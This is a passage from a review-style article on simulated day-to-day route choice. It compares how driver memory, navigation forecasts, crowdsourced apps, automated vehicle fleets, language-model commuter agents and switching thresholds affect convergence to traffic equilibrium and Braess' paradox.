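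| Fastest route by past trips, chosen at the origin | Much larger departures, especially at high densities, and great variability |

Lassarre and colleagues took the routes and probabilities for the two static rules from the calculated equilibrium, so the results for these rules confirm the formulas. In the TASEP network, by contrast, fixed and random routes led to different equilibria.

Drivers who chose their route at the origin from the current queues kept using the shortcut even with more than 400 vehicles, perhaps because the rule doesn't account for how queues change during the trip. They take the shortcut whenever both city queues contain fewer than 100 cars, because each city road then takes less time than a motorway. But they join the second queue only after leaving the first, up to a whole time unit later, when it may have grown. Letting them choose again at the end of the first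 city road removes this delay, and it brought the average travel time almost back to equilibrium.

If the delay on the shared first road causes the swings of forecast followers in the Cologne five-link network, letting drivers choose again with fresh information should reduce them. The queueing results are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm it, because they cover only average times.

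Under the last rule in the table, drivers picked the route with the lowest mean time over its last ten journeys. Their travel times departed further from equilibrium than under any other rule. Memories of two or five journeys gave similar results. Lassarre and colleagues also simulated drivers who chose a route once, based on their initial travel times, and kept it. Almost all of these drivers chose the same route.

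### Whose memory is it?

Memory appears to have brought drivers to equilibrium in one Braess network and driven them away from it in another. However, Lassarre and colleagues don't make clear whose trips their drivers remember. They write that drivers use "their ten past travel times", which suggests a private record, but also that the rule uses "the last ten journeys on each route", which could mean the last ten by anyone. The simulation they published online doesn't resolve this because it covers only the choice by current queues at the origin.

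If the record is shared, the results hardly contradict the Cologne findings, because drivers would be using shared past times, which already produced oscillation in the work of Wahle and colleagues. A shared record would also explain why the length of memory has no effect. With 300 vehicles at equilibrium, each route completes about 50 trips per time unit, so the last ten trips ended within the last 0.2 units, a tenth of the length of a trip. Drivers would therefore react to nearly the same moment in the past whether they averaged two trips or ten.

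If the record is private, ten trips on one route span at least 20 time units, and two trips span at least four. Drivers with the longer memory should then react much more slowly, which would probably affect the results. The results therefore seem to fit a shared record better, though this is an inference that Lassarre and colleagues do not report.

Even on the private reading, the two models differ in several other ways:

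| | Bittihn and Schadschneider | Lassarre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of memory | 30 rounds | 2, 5 or 10 journeys per route |
| Random choices | 10 per cent | None stated |
| Switching threshold | 10 sweeps | None stated |
| Changes of route on the way | When blocked at a junction | None |
| Typical random variation on an empty long road | About 4 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Can a full road block the road before it? | Yes | No |

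Random choice may be the most important of these if memories are private. A driver who always takes the route with the best remembered time learns nothing about the others, so one unlucky trip can put her off a good route until her estimates for all the other routes are worse. The random choices in the Cologne model give her a chance to correct the mistake. Without them, early luck could decide which routes drivers settle on, and repeated runs could have very different results. Lassarre and colleagues' drivers who chose once and never learned again are an extreme case.

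Random variation in travel times would make such mistakes common. On the queueing network's motorways, one trip in 20 takes more than three times the mean. An average of ten motorway trips is typically off by 0.32 units, or 16 per cent of a two-unit trip. For a lone car on a 500-cell TASEP road, an average of 30 trips is typically within four sweeps, or less than 1 per cent, of the true value. Queues add to the variation in both models, but drivers on the Cologne network start with much more reliable memories.

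The missing threshold could matter for the same reason. If drivers switch for any difference in travel time, however small, random variation alone keeps them moving between equally fast routes. The Cologne threshold prevents some of this switching.

The traffic models seem less likely to explain the difference. A full TASEP road can block the one before it, which should make equilibrium harder rather than easier to reach in the Cologne network. Equilibrium is still harder to reach at high densities in both models. In the Cologne network, for example, fluctuations persisted with 712 cars.

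None of these explanations has been tested. Lassarre and colleagues varied memory length but none of the other features. The simplest test would be to give drivers in the queueing network private 30-trip memories, first without random choices and then with them. If travel times approached equilibrium only in the second case, exploration would be the likely cause.

### Independent mistakes in a crowded city

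Lassarre and colleagues call their memory rule a minority game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two options and those who choose the less popular one win. *Minority Game* (Chmura, Pitz and Schreckenberg, 2004) presents it as a choice between two roads. In the usual version, all players see the same record of past winners, so the name also fits somewhat better with the reading in which drivers share one memory.

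*Adaptive drivers in a model of urban traffic*, by De Martino, Marsili and Mulet, extends the idea to a whole city, a grid of 200 streets. Each driver has her own start and destination, with two possible routes between them, each 50 streets long. Each day she learns how many drivers used every street and subtracts a penalty for crowding from each route's score. The next day she takes the route with the higher total score. Old days never lose their influence, as with the drivers who add up experience in Li and colleagues' model.

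With few drivers, learning from past traffic helps them avoid crowded streets, and traffic is more even than if everyone chose at random. But at about three drivers per street, the streets become balanced, in the sense that each has the same average traffic, so no route is reliably better than another. Drivers keep switching anyway, many of them at once, and daily fluctuations grow sharply. Above this density, drivers who learn from past traffic do worse than those who choose at random.

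De Martino and colleagues then added random errors to what each driver knows about the route she didn't take. In a city of 1,024 drivers, or about five per street, moderate errors reduced the fluctuations well below the level that random choice would produce. The errors must be independent, because a mistake that all drivers share would still move them together. Without errors, fluctuations were smaller when drivers started with more varied preferences.

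This is some of the best support for the idea that private memories help because they differ. All the drivers start from the same facts about traffic, and their separate mistakes are enough to stop them from responding in unison. The result also gives some reason to expect that independent forecast errors would steady the followers in the Cologne network. But the city model has no moving cars, queues or delays within a day, so it can't show how large the effect would be in that network.

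A second change, making drivers count their own car when they judge a route they didn't take, removed the fluctuations completely. A driver normally sees the traffic on that route without her car in it, so the route looks better than it would have been, like the empty new road in Braess' example. With the correction, each driver in the city model settles on one route and stays there, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. Counting one more car changes the estimate only slightly on a busy street, but it can decide whether a driver switches when two routes are almost equally fast.

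Limited knowledge can also help in more conventional traffic models, though perhaps only slightly. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, travellers chose both a route and a departure time, and traffic was furthest from equilibrium when they had complete information about all the alternatives. But total travel cost with complete information was only about 0.2 per cent higher than in the best case with incomplete information.

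### Commuters run by a language model

In the simulations so far, a formula determines what drivers do with their memories. Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, let a large language model make the choices instead. Each of 40 simulated commuters has a record of her own past trips and no contact with the others. Every day she chooses between two routes, which take

$$t_1 = 20 + 3f_1 \quad \text{and} \quad t_2 = 40 + f_2$$

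minutes when $f_1$ and $f_2$ commuters use them. The equilibrium is 15 commuters on route 1 and 25 on route 2, with 65 minutes on each.

On the first day, all 40 commuters took route 1, which is faster when empty, and needed 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, the split reached 15 on route 1 and 25 on route 2, and stayed there for the rest of the 20-day simulation. The commuters had stopped switching, so they met all three standards of convergence. This is the only split at which no driver can gain by switching. With 14 commuters on route 1, a driver on route 2 could still save a minute by moving.

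It is less clear that memory caused the stability. After the first day, all the commuters remembered route 1 taking 140 minutes, and the obvious response was for everyone to switch to route 2, which would then have taken 80 minutes. Anyone who compared the two times would have stayed on route 2, although a driver alone on route 1 would need only 23 minutes. A population with private memories could therefore have settled far from equilibrium.

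Liu and colleagues make this less likely by instructing the language model's commuters to be reluctant to change their habits and to bear in mind that other people are adjusting too. In a separate experiment, where commuters chose when to leave for work instead of which route to take, Liu and colleagues removed these instructions one at a time but left the commuters' memories in place. Without the reminder about other people, commuters tended to leave earlier and earlier to escape congestion that shifted earlier as they did. Without the instruction to be reluctant to change, they overreacted and converged slowly or not at all.

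They report no such test for route choice, so the same instructions may not have been essential there. But the departure-time experiment suggests that private memory works best when combined with habit. The switching threshold gives the Cologne drivers a form of habit as well.

### When old information outlives the traffic it describes

Memory that steadies traffic can also make drivers slow to notice a real change. Paul, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps*, simulated 1,000 vehicles near a motorway junction where cars joining and leaving had to cross each other's paths. Drivers going straight on could stay in the lane next to the ramps or move over to avoid the crossing traffic. Some vehicles were automated and took account of other people's delays as well as their own.

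The automated vehicles need estimates of the share of traffic entering, leaving or passing through, but their measurements are noisy. Paul and colleagues compared vehicles that use only their latest measurement with vehicles that pool all measurements so far into a shared belief. If one measurement has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $t$ independent ones has variance $\sigma^2/t$. Both estimates are correct on average, and the difference in cost between the lanes depends linearly on the estimate, so the expected adjustment and the equilibrium are the same in both cases. In the simulations, vehicles with shared beliefs performed more like vehicles with perfect information.

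Shared memory clearly helps here, whereas the drivers in Wahle and colleagues' study oscillated. This is probably because the vehicles remember something their own choices don't affect. Moving to another lane doesn't change how many cars want to leave the motorway, so sharing that information can't make it wrong. The vehicles also adjust their choices in small steps. The study therefore supports averaging to reduce noise, but it doesn't test whether private memories are steadier than shared ones when drivers remember travel times.

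The drawback appeared when Paul and colleagues suddenly changed the mix of traffic after 400 steps. By then each new measurement had a weight of only about 1/400 in the shared average, so recovery could take hundreds of steps. When they discounted old measurements by 5 per cent per step, the vehicles recovered within a few steps. In the long run, this discounting gives the latest measurement a weight of 0.05 and reduces random error to about 16 per cent of that in a single measurement, so the vehicles keep most of the benefit of a long memory.

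The 30-round memory in the Cologne model limits this problem on routes that drivers use regularly. But if a route they had abandoned improved permanently, they would discover the improvement mainly through random choices, and real commuters might take longer if they rarely experiment.

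## Simulations that mix informed drivers with drivers who rely on memory

On most real roads, some drivers follow an app and others go by what they remember. Bittihn and Schadschneider simulated this mixture in state 3, where 248 cars share the network and road 5 has 37 cells. They gave the forecast to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the drivers, and the others relied on their memories of the last 30 rounds. The article's text and the caption of its results list the five mixtures in opposite orders. The caption seems to be right, because only drivers with memory need a warm-up, and the caption assigns the one column without a warm-up to the forecast-only population.

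### Five mixtures on the Braess network

Without road 5, the mix of informed and memory-based drivers made little difference. At every ratio, the average times on the two old routes became equal, close to the equilibrium value of 764 sweeps. About half the cars used each route, and most drivers kept to one route.

With road 5, nearly everyone avoided route 23 whatever share of drivers followed the forecast, and routes 14 and 153 each carried about half the traffic. As that share rose, more drivers switched routes and the division of traffic between 14 and 153 fluctuated more. When everyone followed the forecast, about half of the drivers changed route every round.

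This doesn't prove that forecast followers make the drivers who rely on memory switch routes more often. Suppose followers always switch in half of their rounds and drivers with memory in only 7 per cent, the rate their random choices alone would produce. The overall switching rate would then be about 18, 29 and 39 per cent in the three mixed populations. Higher rates would suggest that the groups affect each other's switching, but Bittihn and Schadschneider plot the switches for all drivers together.

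The gap between the average times on routes 14 and 153 was almost zero with memory alone and larger with the forecast alone, but it didn't grow steadily across the mixes in between. This may be because drivers with memory correct lasting errors in the forecast. Because the forecast leaves out queues, it can make one route look too fast for a long time. Drivers who average a month of trips would find that route slow and leave it. They might offset the bias even when they are a minority, though they react too slowly to counter the swings from round to round.

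The new road lengthened trips at every split between informed drivers and drivers who relied on memory, and average times on both main routes stayed between the mixed and pure equilibrium benchmarks. Drivers switched routes more often but still did not reach the faster mixed equilibrium.

Bittihn and Schadschneider report no sudden change from one split of drivers to the next, although the two-route theory predicts a critical share for followers of yesterday's times. A rough calculation suggests why. At the pure equilibrium, a trip on route 153 takes 978 sweeps, of which road 1 accounts for perhaps 200 to 300 and road 5 for about 45. To account for the rest, road 3, which has 100 cells, must be more than 80 per cent full. Adding or removing one car on such a road changes the forecast by at least 25 sweeps, while the switching threshold is 10. Even a few followers would therefore nearly always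 see a difference large enough to make them switch, and more followers would make the swings larger. If there is a critical share in this state, it is probably well below 25 per cent.

Bittihn and Schadschneider tested mixtures only in state 3. State 2 would be a more revealing test, because the new road shortened trips there when all drivers relied on memory and lengthened them when all drivers followed the forecast. At some mix of the two, the road must stop being useful.

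### App users who supply the app's data

Each driver in the Cologne model has one source of information, and the forecast uses the positions of all cars. In *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support*, Storch, Schröder and Timme (2020) simulated commuters who combine an app with their own experience. The app's data come only from its users' trips.

Their 1,000 commuters choose between two routes once a day. Route 2 always takes one time unit. Route 1 takes

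$$\left(\frac{n}{700}\right)^4$$

units when $n$ commuters use it, so it is very fast when quiet and slower than route 2 when more than 700 people choose it. At the user equilibrium, 700 commuters take route 1 and everyone's trip takes one unit.

Every commuter keeps an estimate $x_t$ of each route's travel time and updates it after the day's trip:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + (1-\kappa)\,a_t\,(T_t - x_t) + \kappa\,(\tau_{t+1} - x_t).$$

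Here $T_t$ is the route's travel time that day, and $a_t$ is 1 if she drove it and 0 if she didn't. The app's latest figure for the route is $\tau_{t+1}$, and $\kappa$ is her trust in the app.

Commuters without the app have $\kappa = 0$, so their estimate for a route is the time of their latest trip on it. App users have $\kappa = 0.5$. After driving a route, they average their own time with the app's figure. For the route they didn't drive, they move their old estimate halfway towards the app's figure. The app's figure moves halfway towards the latest travel time every day if at least one user drove the route.

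Commuters choose routes by a logit rule with sensitivity $\beta$. A commuter has an 82 per cent chance of taking a route that seems one unit faster when $\beta = 1.5$, and a 99 per cent chance when $\beta = 4.5$.

Storch and colleagues gave the app to 700 of the 1,000 commuters. At $\beta = 1.5$, users and non-users took route 1 equally often, just as they did without the app. At $\beta = 4.5$, users took up most of the space on route 1 and non-users moved to route 2. This separation begins at a critical sensitivity that is always close to 2 in their simulations, although the other parameters shift it slightly.

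They attribute the separation to how fast each group learns. Users hear about both routes every day, while non-users have to try a route to find out how long it takes. Users therefore fill route 1 first, and non-users who try it find it crowded.

When sensitivity ($\beta$) is high, one bad trip on route 1 keeps non-users on route 2 for weeks. Suppose route 1 takes 1.7 units on a day when 800 commuters use it, and 0.9 on every other day. A non-user who drove it on the bad day will remember 1.7 until she tries it again. Her chance of trying it on a given day is 4 per cent at $\beta = 4.5$, compared with 26 per cent at $\beta = 1.5$. An app user who made the same trip will have an estimate below 1 again within five days, even if she avoids route 1 in the meantime. Non-users don't make the same mistake about route 2, because its travel time never changes.

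One bad trip is less likely to mislead the Cologne drivers for so long, because they have a longer memory and sometimes choose at random. The losses of Storch and colleagues' non-users are therefore weak evidence about commuters who remember a month of trips.

The assumptions about app users also need testing. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) fitted a model of smoothed experience and logit choice to laboratory data. The model explained much of the variation in people's choices when they had no traffic information, but was inadequate when they received information during the trip. The simulated app users in Storch and colleagues' model learn by a similar rule that adds the app's figure, and this rule may be too simple for the same reason.

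### Who gains and who pays

When the number of app users is small compared with the capacity of route 1, their trips take less time than those of non-users. As the number of users approaches that capacity, both groups take longer on average than they would if nobody had the app. When the number of users far exceeds that capacity, their trips can take longer than those of non-users.

Below the critical sensitivity, the share of informed drivers does not affect the average travel time across all drivers. Above it, the average rises steadily with that share. When 70 per cent of commuters use the app and route 1 is narrow, widening that route slightly makes the average trip longer.

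Some of this loss may come from traffic moving closer to user equilibrium, where the average trip takes 1 unit. Total travel time would be lowest with about 468 commuters on route 1, and the average trip would then take 0.63 units. Without the app, commuters' imperfect choices leave some space on route 1, which makes it faster than route 2, and app users fill that space. A longer average trip therefore doesn't prove that traffic has moved away from equilibrium, unless the average rises above 1 unit.

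*The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network* (Saray, Pozderac and colleagues, 2025) studies traffic on large grids with two types of road. Slow roads always take one time unit, and fast roads take $x$ units when they carry a share $x$ of the traffic. All drivers are equally unsure which type a road is, so they estimate its travel time as a weighted average of its true time and the time it would take if it were the other type. Any weight on the wrong type up to one third improved traffic, and about one third was best.

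This happens because uncertain drivers act as if they cared about the delay they cause. With a weight of one third, a fast road seems to take $(2x+1)/3$ and a nearly empty slow road about $2/3$. Subtracting $1/3$ from both and multiplying by 3 gives $2x$ and $1$, which is how much extra traffic on each type of road adds to total travel time. The subtraction doesn't affect which route looks best, because all routes through the grid contain the same number of roads. The largest improvement was only about 5 per cent, and Saray and colleagues varied how much every driver knows, not the share of drivers who are informed. Still, their result gives a reason other than overreaction why informing everybody could make trips longer.

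### How a fast road ends up empty

Storch and colleagues found a more serious failure when they lowered the capacity of route 1 from 700 to 200 and kept 700 app users with $\beta = 4.5$. The traffic went through a repeating cycle:

1. Route 1 is almost empty and therefore fast. But no app user has driven it recently, so the app still shows an old, slow time.
2. A user takes it by chance, and her short trip lowers the app's figure. In the run they describe, a second chance trip was needed before route 1 looked faster than route 2.
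3. The next day about 70 per cent of users, or roughly 490 people, switch to a road with a capacity of 200.
4. The road jams, the app's figure shoots up, and the users all go back to route 2. Non-users who were caught in the jam learn to avoid route 1 too.

The cycle repeats every few hundred days. Between the jams, route 1 may be completely unused.

On those quiet days, everyone takes route 2 and travels for one time unit, the same as at user equilibrium. But the system is far from equilibrium, because any single commuter could switch to route 1 and arrive almost at once. A researcher who checked travel times only on the used routes would miss this.

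The Cologne forecast can't go out of date in this way. It is based on car counts, so it always shows an empty road as empty, even if nobody has driven it recently. Drivers with private memories can also abandon a good route, but a driver who rediscovers it tells nobody else. The cycle requires both a record that depends on users' trips and a large group that acts on that record.

### Whether there is a critical informed share

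The two studies differ in almost everything except the question:

| | Bittihn and Schadschneider | Storch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of uninformed drivers | Average of own trips in the last 30 rounds | Latest trip on each route |
| Information of informed drivers | Forecast only | App and own experience, with equal weight |
| Updates | Live, at every decision | Once a day |
| Figures for an unused route | Always current | Out of date until an app user drives it |
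| Capacity of the roads | The same in every mixture | Varied on route 1, unlimited on route 2 |
| Effect of a higher informed share | More switching and larger fluctuations | None at low sensitivity, longer average trips at high sensitivity |

Neither simulation supports a general critical share of informed drivers. In the Cologne network, instability grew gradually across the five splits. In Storch and colleagues' model, the parameter with a critical value is a sensitivity, and the informed share matters mainly relative to the fast road's capacity. With 700 users, a capacity of 700 leads to separation, while a capacity of 200 leads to the cycle of abandoned routes.

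Klein, Levy and Ben-Elia (2018), in *An agent-based model of the emergence of cooperation*, cite a day-to-day simulation by Shang and colleagues in which a wider spread of information was associated with convergence to user equilibrium, so more information doesn't always make traffic less stable.

### Navigation apps in three Italian cities

Recent work on real street networks also provides evidence against a single critical share. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They obtained recommended routes from commercial services and raised the share of drivers who followed them from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. The other drivers took the simulator's fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge.

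In heavy traffic, the number of different streets in use rose slightly until adoption reached 25 to 50 per cent, depending on the city and service. Beyond that it fell, by up to 14 per cent at full adoption. Carbon dioxide emissions per vehicle were lowest at very different shares:

| City | Service | Adoption with the lowest emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | Services in general | 70–80% |
| Milan | Google Maps and TomTom services | 100% |
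| Milan | Mapbox | 60% |
| Milan | Bing Maps | 70% |
| Rome | Bing Maps | 20% |
| Rome | Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom Fastest | 40% |
| Rome | TomTom Shortest | 60% |
| Rome | TomTom Eco-routing | 70% |

The effect of exceeding the best share of app users also differed. If everyone in Rome followed Bing Maps, emissions would be 9 per cent higher than if no one used an app. In Milan, emissions would be 19 to 22 per cent lower if everyone used Google Maps or a TomTom service than if no one did.

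Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that how busy the main roads already were explains much of this. In Florence, the apps moved traffic to a major road with spare capacity, but in Rome they sent more cars to roads that were already busy. In the researchers' tests on an artificial grid, emissions kept falling as adoption rose when all vehicles had the same start and destination, although drivers used fewer streets. The benefit levelled off when two streams of traffic crossed in the middle.

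These simulations contain no day-to-day learning. The services recommended routes for typical traffic and didn't adjust them when the recommendations caused jams. The losses at high adoption therefore come from sending many drivers down the same roads, without the delayed reactions that produce swings. Cornacchia and colleagues expect feedback between drivers and apps to make the concentration worse. The day-to-day models suggest that feedback could also relieve some of it, if apps learned that the recommended roads had become slow. The results also don't show how close traffic came to user equilibrium, since emissions can fall while travel times on the used routes remain unequal.

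### Fleets that route their cars together

An operator of connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) could choose routes for a whole fleet at once, whereas app users respond to the same information but still choose for themselves. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulated this with 1,000 drivers and two routes. Route A takes 5 minutes when empty but clogs quickly, and route B takes 15 minutes and has more capacity.

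Human drivers learn only from their own trips, giving the latest one a weight of 20 per cent, and make one choice in ten at random. They also have fixed personal preferences for one route or the other. After 200 days, a fleet replaces some of these drivers. Each day, its operator correctly predicts how many humans will take each route, then divides the fleet between the two routes to suit its own goal.

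A small fleet that minimised its own travel time gained at the human drivers' expense. According to the model's formulas, roughly 660 of the 1,000 human drivers settle on route A, which then takes about 14 minutes, compared with almost 18 on route B. Some people stay on B because they prefer it. The fleet's operator has no such preference and sends every car to A, which slows down the human drivers there.

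The effect on humans reversed when the fleet reached about 25 per cent of the traffic. In a large fleet, every extra car on route A delays many of the operator's other cars, so the operator benefits from sending some of them to B. This brings traffic closer to the system optimum, in which about 60 per cent use A. Both groups then had shorter trips than before the fleet arrived, and humans gained more. The 25 per cent threshold applies to one level of congestion and one range of preferences. In light traffic, larger fleets made humans worse off.

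A large fleet could keep traffic from settling if its operator tried to make human drivers' trips as long as possible. The resulting oscillations lengthened everyone's trips. Operators might have a reason to do this, because when drivers could freely join or leave the fleet, the strategies that harmed human drivers ended up with the largest fleets.

*Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) develops this idea for operators whose income is proportional to their number of users. In the paper's model, 200 drivers have two identical routes, each of which takes $5\,(1 + (q/100)^2)$ minutes when it carries $q$ cars. At equilibrium, each route carries 100 cars and takes 10 minutes. To attract more customers, an operator picks a route at random each day and overloads it, so that independent drivers can't tell which route will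 be faster.

For example, suppose an operator with 100 cars sends 80 to one route and 20 to the other, while 100 independent drivers split evenly. The first route takes 13.5 minutes and the second takes 7.5. Independent drivers average 10.5 minutes, half a minute more than at equilibrium, and fleet passengers average 12.3. But passengers don't have to drive, so a typical person in the model counts a minute in the fleet as 0.7 minutes. Their trip feels like 8.6 minutes, so some independent drivers will want to join.

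With a single fleet, randomised routing won more customers than an even split, but the results were mixed when two fleets competed. Jamróz and colleagues propose paying operators partly for keeping everyone's average travel time low. This payment scheme made the randomised strategies less successful.

Such a fleet can meet the standard of equal average times, because each route is the slow one about half the time, but the route shares swing every day by design. Memory doesn't help independent drivers, because yesterday's slow route is as likely as the other to be slow today. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) calls the outcome a dynamic equilibrium if no driver wants to join or leave a fleet, and a nested equilibrium if all route choices are also fixed. A fleet that randomises could reach a dynamic equilibrium but not a nested one.

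### AI agents among human drivers

Drivers who all reason the same way can move together even without a central operator. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 AI agents choose every day between two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone uses it, so an even split gives everybody 60. Each agent was a separate call to the same OpenAI language model, with a record of its own last five trips.

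Private memory did not stop these agents from switching roads. With no other information, 99 per cent changed roads every day and trips averaged 96 minutes. In one run, the split between the roads went from 29 and 21 to 48 and 2 in a single day, because everyone on the slower road switched and almost everyone on the faster road stayed. The agents' memories differed only in which road they had used, and those who had used the same road drew the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues' language-model commuters did settle, but they had instructions to be reluctant to change.

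Publishing the previous day's times on both roads reduced the average to 71 minutes. The same information had the opposite effect on simulated drivers who learned by a logit rule. They split almost evenly between the roads when they relied on experience, but began to oscillate when they saw the published times. Informing a given share of drivers may therefore worsen traffic for one population but not for another on the same roads.

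Ezaki and colleagues then told some agents which road had been less crowded and warned them that many others might switch to it. The rest continued to see the published times. With 20 agents, trips averaged:

| Agents who got the warning | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 |

The best share of agents to warn was around 30 per cent, because that put about half of all agents on the road that had been less crowded. About 70 per cent of agents who saw the published times chose that road, compared with only 4 per cent of those who got the warning, so the overall share was $0.7 \times 70 + 0.3 \times 4$, or about 50 per cent. A population that responded differently to either message would have a different best share.

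Finally, they mixed people with AI agents in groups of 20 and gave everyone the warning. All-human groups stayed close to an even split, but the agents nearly always avoided the less crowded road. The people in the mixed groups increasingly took it:

| AI agents in the group | People who took the less crowded road | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
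| 5 | 65% | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 83% | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 91% | 44 | 80 | 71 |

With up to 10 agents, people could nearly balance the roads by doing the opposite of the agents. With 15 agents on one road, at most five cars could take the other. The limit here is half the traffic because each road carries half at equilibrium. On unequal roads, people could compensate unless more agents crowded onto one road than it carries at equilibrium.

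## How the switching threshold affects stability

Many of the simulated drivers who overreact will change route for even a tiny saving in travel time. Real commuters may ignore a saving of half a minute, and a switching threshold makes simulated drivers ignore small savings too. However, it does not limit how many drivers react to a large saving.

Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people often accept a satisfactory option instead of finding the best one, an idea he called bounded rationality. Mahmassani and Chang applied it to traffic in 1987, modelling commuters who choose when to drive through a single bottleneck. They used the term "indifference band" for the range of travel costs within which drivers have no reason to change (Han, Szeto and Friesz, 2014, *Formulation, existence, and computation of boundedly rational dynamic user equilibrium*). Researchers set the band's width by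 surveying road users or fitting a model to observed traffic.

With a threshold of $\varepsilon$, the flows $h$ are a boundedly rational user equilibrium if

$$c_r(h) \le \min_q c_q(h) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every route } r \text{ with } h_r > 0.$$

So no driver could save more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the ordinary user equilibrium.

### A band of resting points

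Suppose 100 drivers choose between two routes, each of which takes $10 + 0.2n$ minutes when $n$ cars use it. At user equilibrium, each route carries 50 cars and takes 20 minutes. With $n$ cars on route 1, that route takes $0.4(n - 50)$ minutes longer than route 2. If drivers switch only to save more than 2 minutes, traffic can settle at any split from 45–55 to 55–45. At 55–45, for example, the routes take 21 and 19 minutes, so no driver switches.

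The width of this band depends on how steeply travel times rise with traffic. If each car added 2 minutes instead of 0.2, one driver switching routes would change the difference in travel time by 4 minutes, and the even split would be the only one at which no driver switched.

Outside the band, the threshold does not keep traffic stable. When 60 drivers take one route and 40 take the other, the trips take 22 and 18 minutes, so all 60 drivers on the slower route have a reason to switch. If they all do, the next day's trip takes 30 minutes on the route everyone has chosen and would take 10 on the empty one. All 100 drivers then switch back, and they continue to alternate between the routes. They would stop only if the threshold were 20 minutes, which is as long as the equilibrium trip.

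Whether traffic reaches the band therefore depends on how many drivers respond at once. Suppose a fixed share of drivers on the slower route switch whenever the difference exceeds 2 minutes. If the share is below about 18 per cent, traffic reaches the band from any starting point, because it can never jump across the band. If the share is 25 per cent, the outcome depends on the starting split. Traffic that begins at 60–40 moves to 45–55 and stays there, but traffic that begins at 58–42, closer to equilibrium, eventually alternates between about 57–43 and 43–57.

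Differences between drivers can also limit the response. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes and one route is 4 minutes slower, only a fifth of its drivers switch, and a 60–40 split becomes 48–52. If thresholds are spread between 0 and 5 minutes, four fifths switch and traffic overshoots badly. In this example, small disturbances die out only if the thresholds extend beyond 10 minutes, which is a lot for a 20-minute trip, so a realistic amount of variation may not be enough.

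### Threshold, habit and random choice

Researchers sometimes call a threshold "inertia", as in *Analysis of Inertial Choice Behaviour based Expected and Experienced Savings*, although the word could equally describe habit. A threshold makes a driver's response depend on the size of the saving. Habit, meaning that only some drivers reconsider their route on a given day, reduces the response to large and small savings alike. Random choice makes some drivers switch even when the new route takes longer.

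The table shows the difference for the same 100 drivers. Under habit, one in ten drivers on the slower route switches each day. Under random choice, one in ten of all drivers picks a route by coin toss, and the rest stay on their current route.

| Rule | From 54–46 | From 60–40 | Later days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 2 minutes | Nobody switches | All 60 switch | Rests at 54–46, or alternates between 0–100 and 100–0 |
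| Habit | About 5 switch | 6 switch | Alternates between about 47–53 and 53–47 |
| Threshold and habit | Nobody switches | 6 switch | Rests at 54–46 from either start |
| Random choice | About 3 leave the slower route and 2 the faster | 3 leave the slower route and 2 the faster | Drifts slowly towards an even split, with constant switching |

Habit prevents large swings in traffic and the threshold prevents small ones, so these drivers stop switching routes only when both are present. Random choice leads to equal travel times here only because the routes are identical. On unequal routes, it would move traffic away from equilibrium.

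A researcher could distinguish between a switching threshold, habit and random choice by following individual drivers. With a threshold, drivers rarely switch below a certain saving and often switch above it. With habit, the switching rate hardly depends on the saving, and with random choice, some drivers leave the faster route. Real drivers probably do all three. Yu and colleagues build the threshold into the random part of a logit model, so it interacts with drivers' errors of perception.

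### Where traffic comes to rest

Convergence is easier to prove for drivers who adjust gradually. Ye and Yang (2017), in *Rational Behavior Adjustment Process with Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium*, extended Smith's model, in which drivers move continuously from slower to faster routes. In their version, drivers switch from one route to another at a rate proportional to the traffic on the slower route and to the amount by which the time saved exceeds the threshold. They proved that traffic approaches the set of boundedly rational equilibria from every starting point if the time on each road depends only on its own traffic. The proof uses Beckmann's sum, which keeps falling until no driver can save more time than the threshold by switching. They also proved convergence for roads that affect each other, if travel times are monotone.

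Under this rule, the rate at which drivers switch routes falls toward zero as the saving from switching approaches the threshold. In the 100-car example, a split that starts at 60–40 changes more slowly as it nears 55–45 and never reaches the middle of the band. The final split therefore depends on the starting split.

Ye and Yang show how much the end point can vary on a Braess network with 10 units of traffic. The network's only user equilibrium puts 3 units on each old route and 4 on the new one, and by their formulas every trip then takes 3.45 time units. With no threshold, traffic reached this equilibrium from every start. With a threshold of 0.3 time units, about 9 per cent of the equilibrium trip time, 30 starts led to 22 different end points. Under another gradual rule, the same 30 starts led to 10 different end points.

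A sharp threshold can cause problems if drivers don't switch more slowly as the difference in travel times approaches it. In another of Ye and Yang's examples, 16 units of traffic use three parallel roads that take 11, 13 and 30 minutes, and the threshold is 2 minutes. Drivers leave the slowest road and spread equally over the two acceptable ones. But as traffic joins, the travel time rises faster on the 13-minute road than on the 11-minute road, so the 13-minute road immediately becomes unacceptable. Drivers then start to leave it, which makes it acceptable again. The model's equations have no ordinary solution at that point.

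Because there are many resting points, a threshold can either prevent Braess' paradox or make it worse. In the six-car example, the first driver to try the new road cuts her time from 83 to 81. If drivers switch only to save more than 2 units and correctly count their own car, nobody tries the new road and everyone keeps the 83-unit trip. If an app showed 70 for the empty route, drivers who believed it would expect to save 13, so they would need a higher threshold to stay put. With a threshold of 12, however, traffic can also rest with four cars on the new route and one on each old route. The new route then takes $50 + 14 + 50 = 114$. A driver who left it would need 102, saving exactly 12, which is not enough to make her switch. The average trip takes about 110 units, compared with 92 at the user equilibrium.

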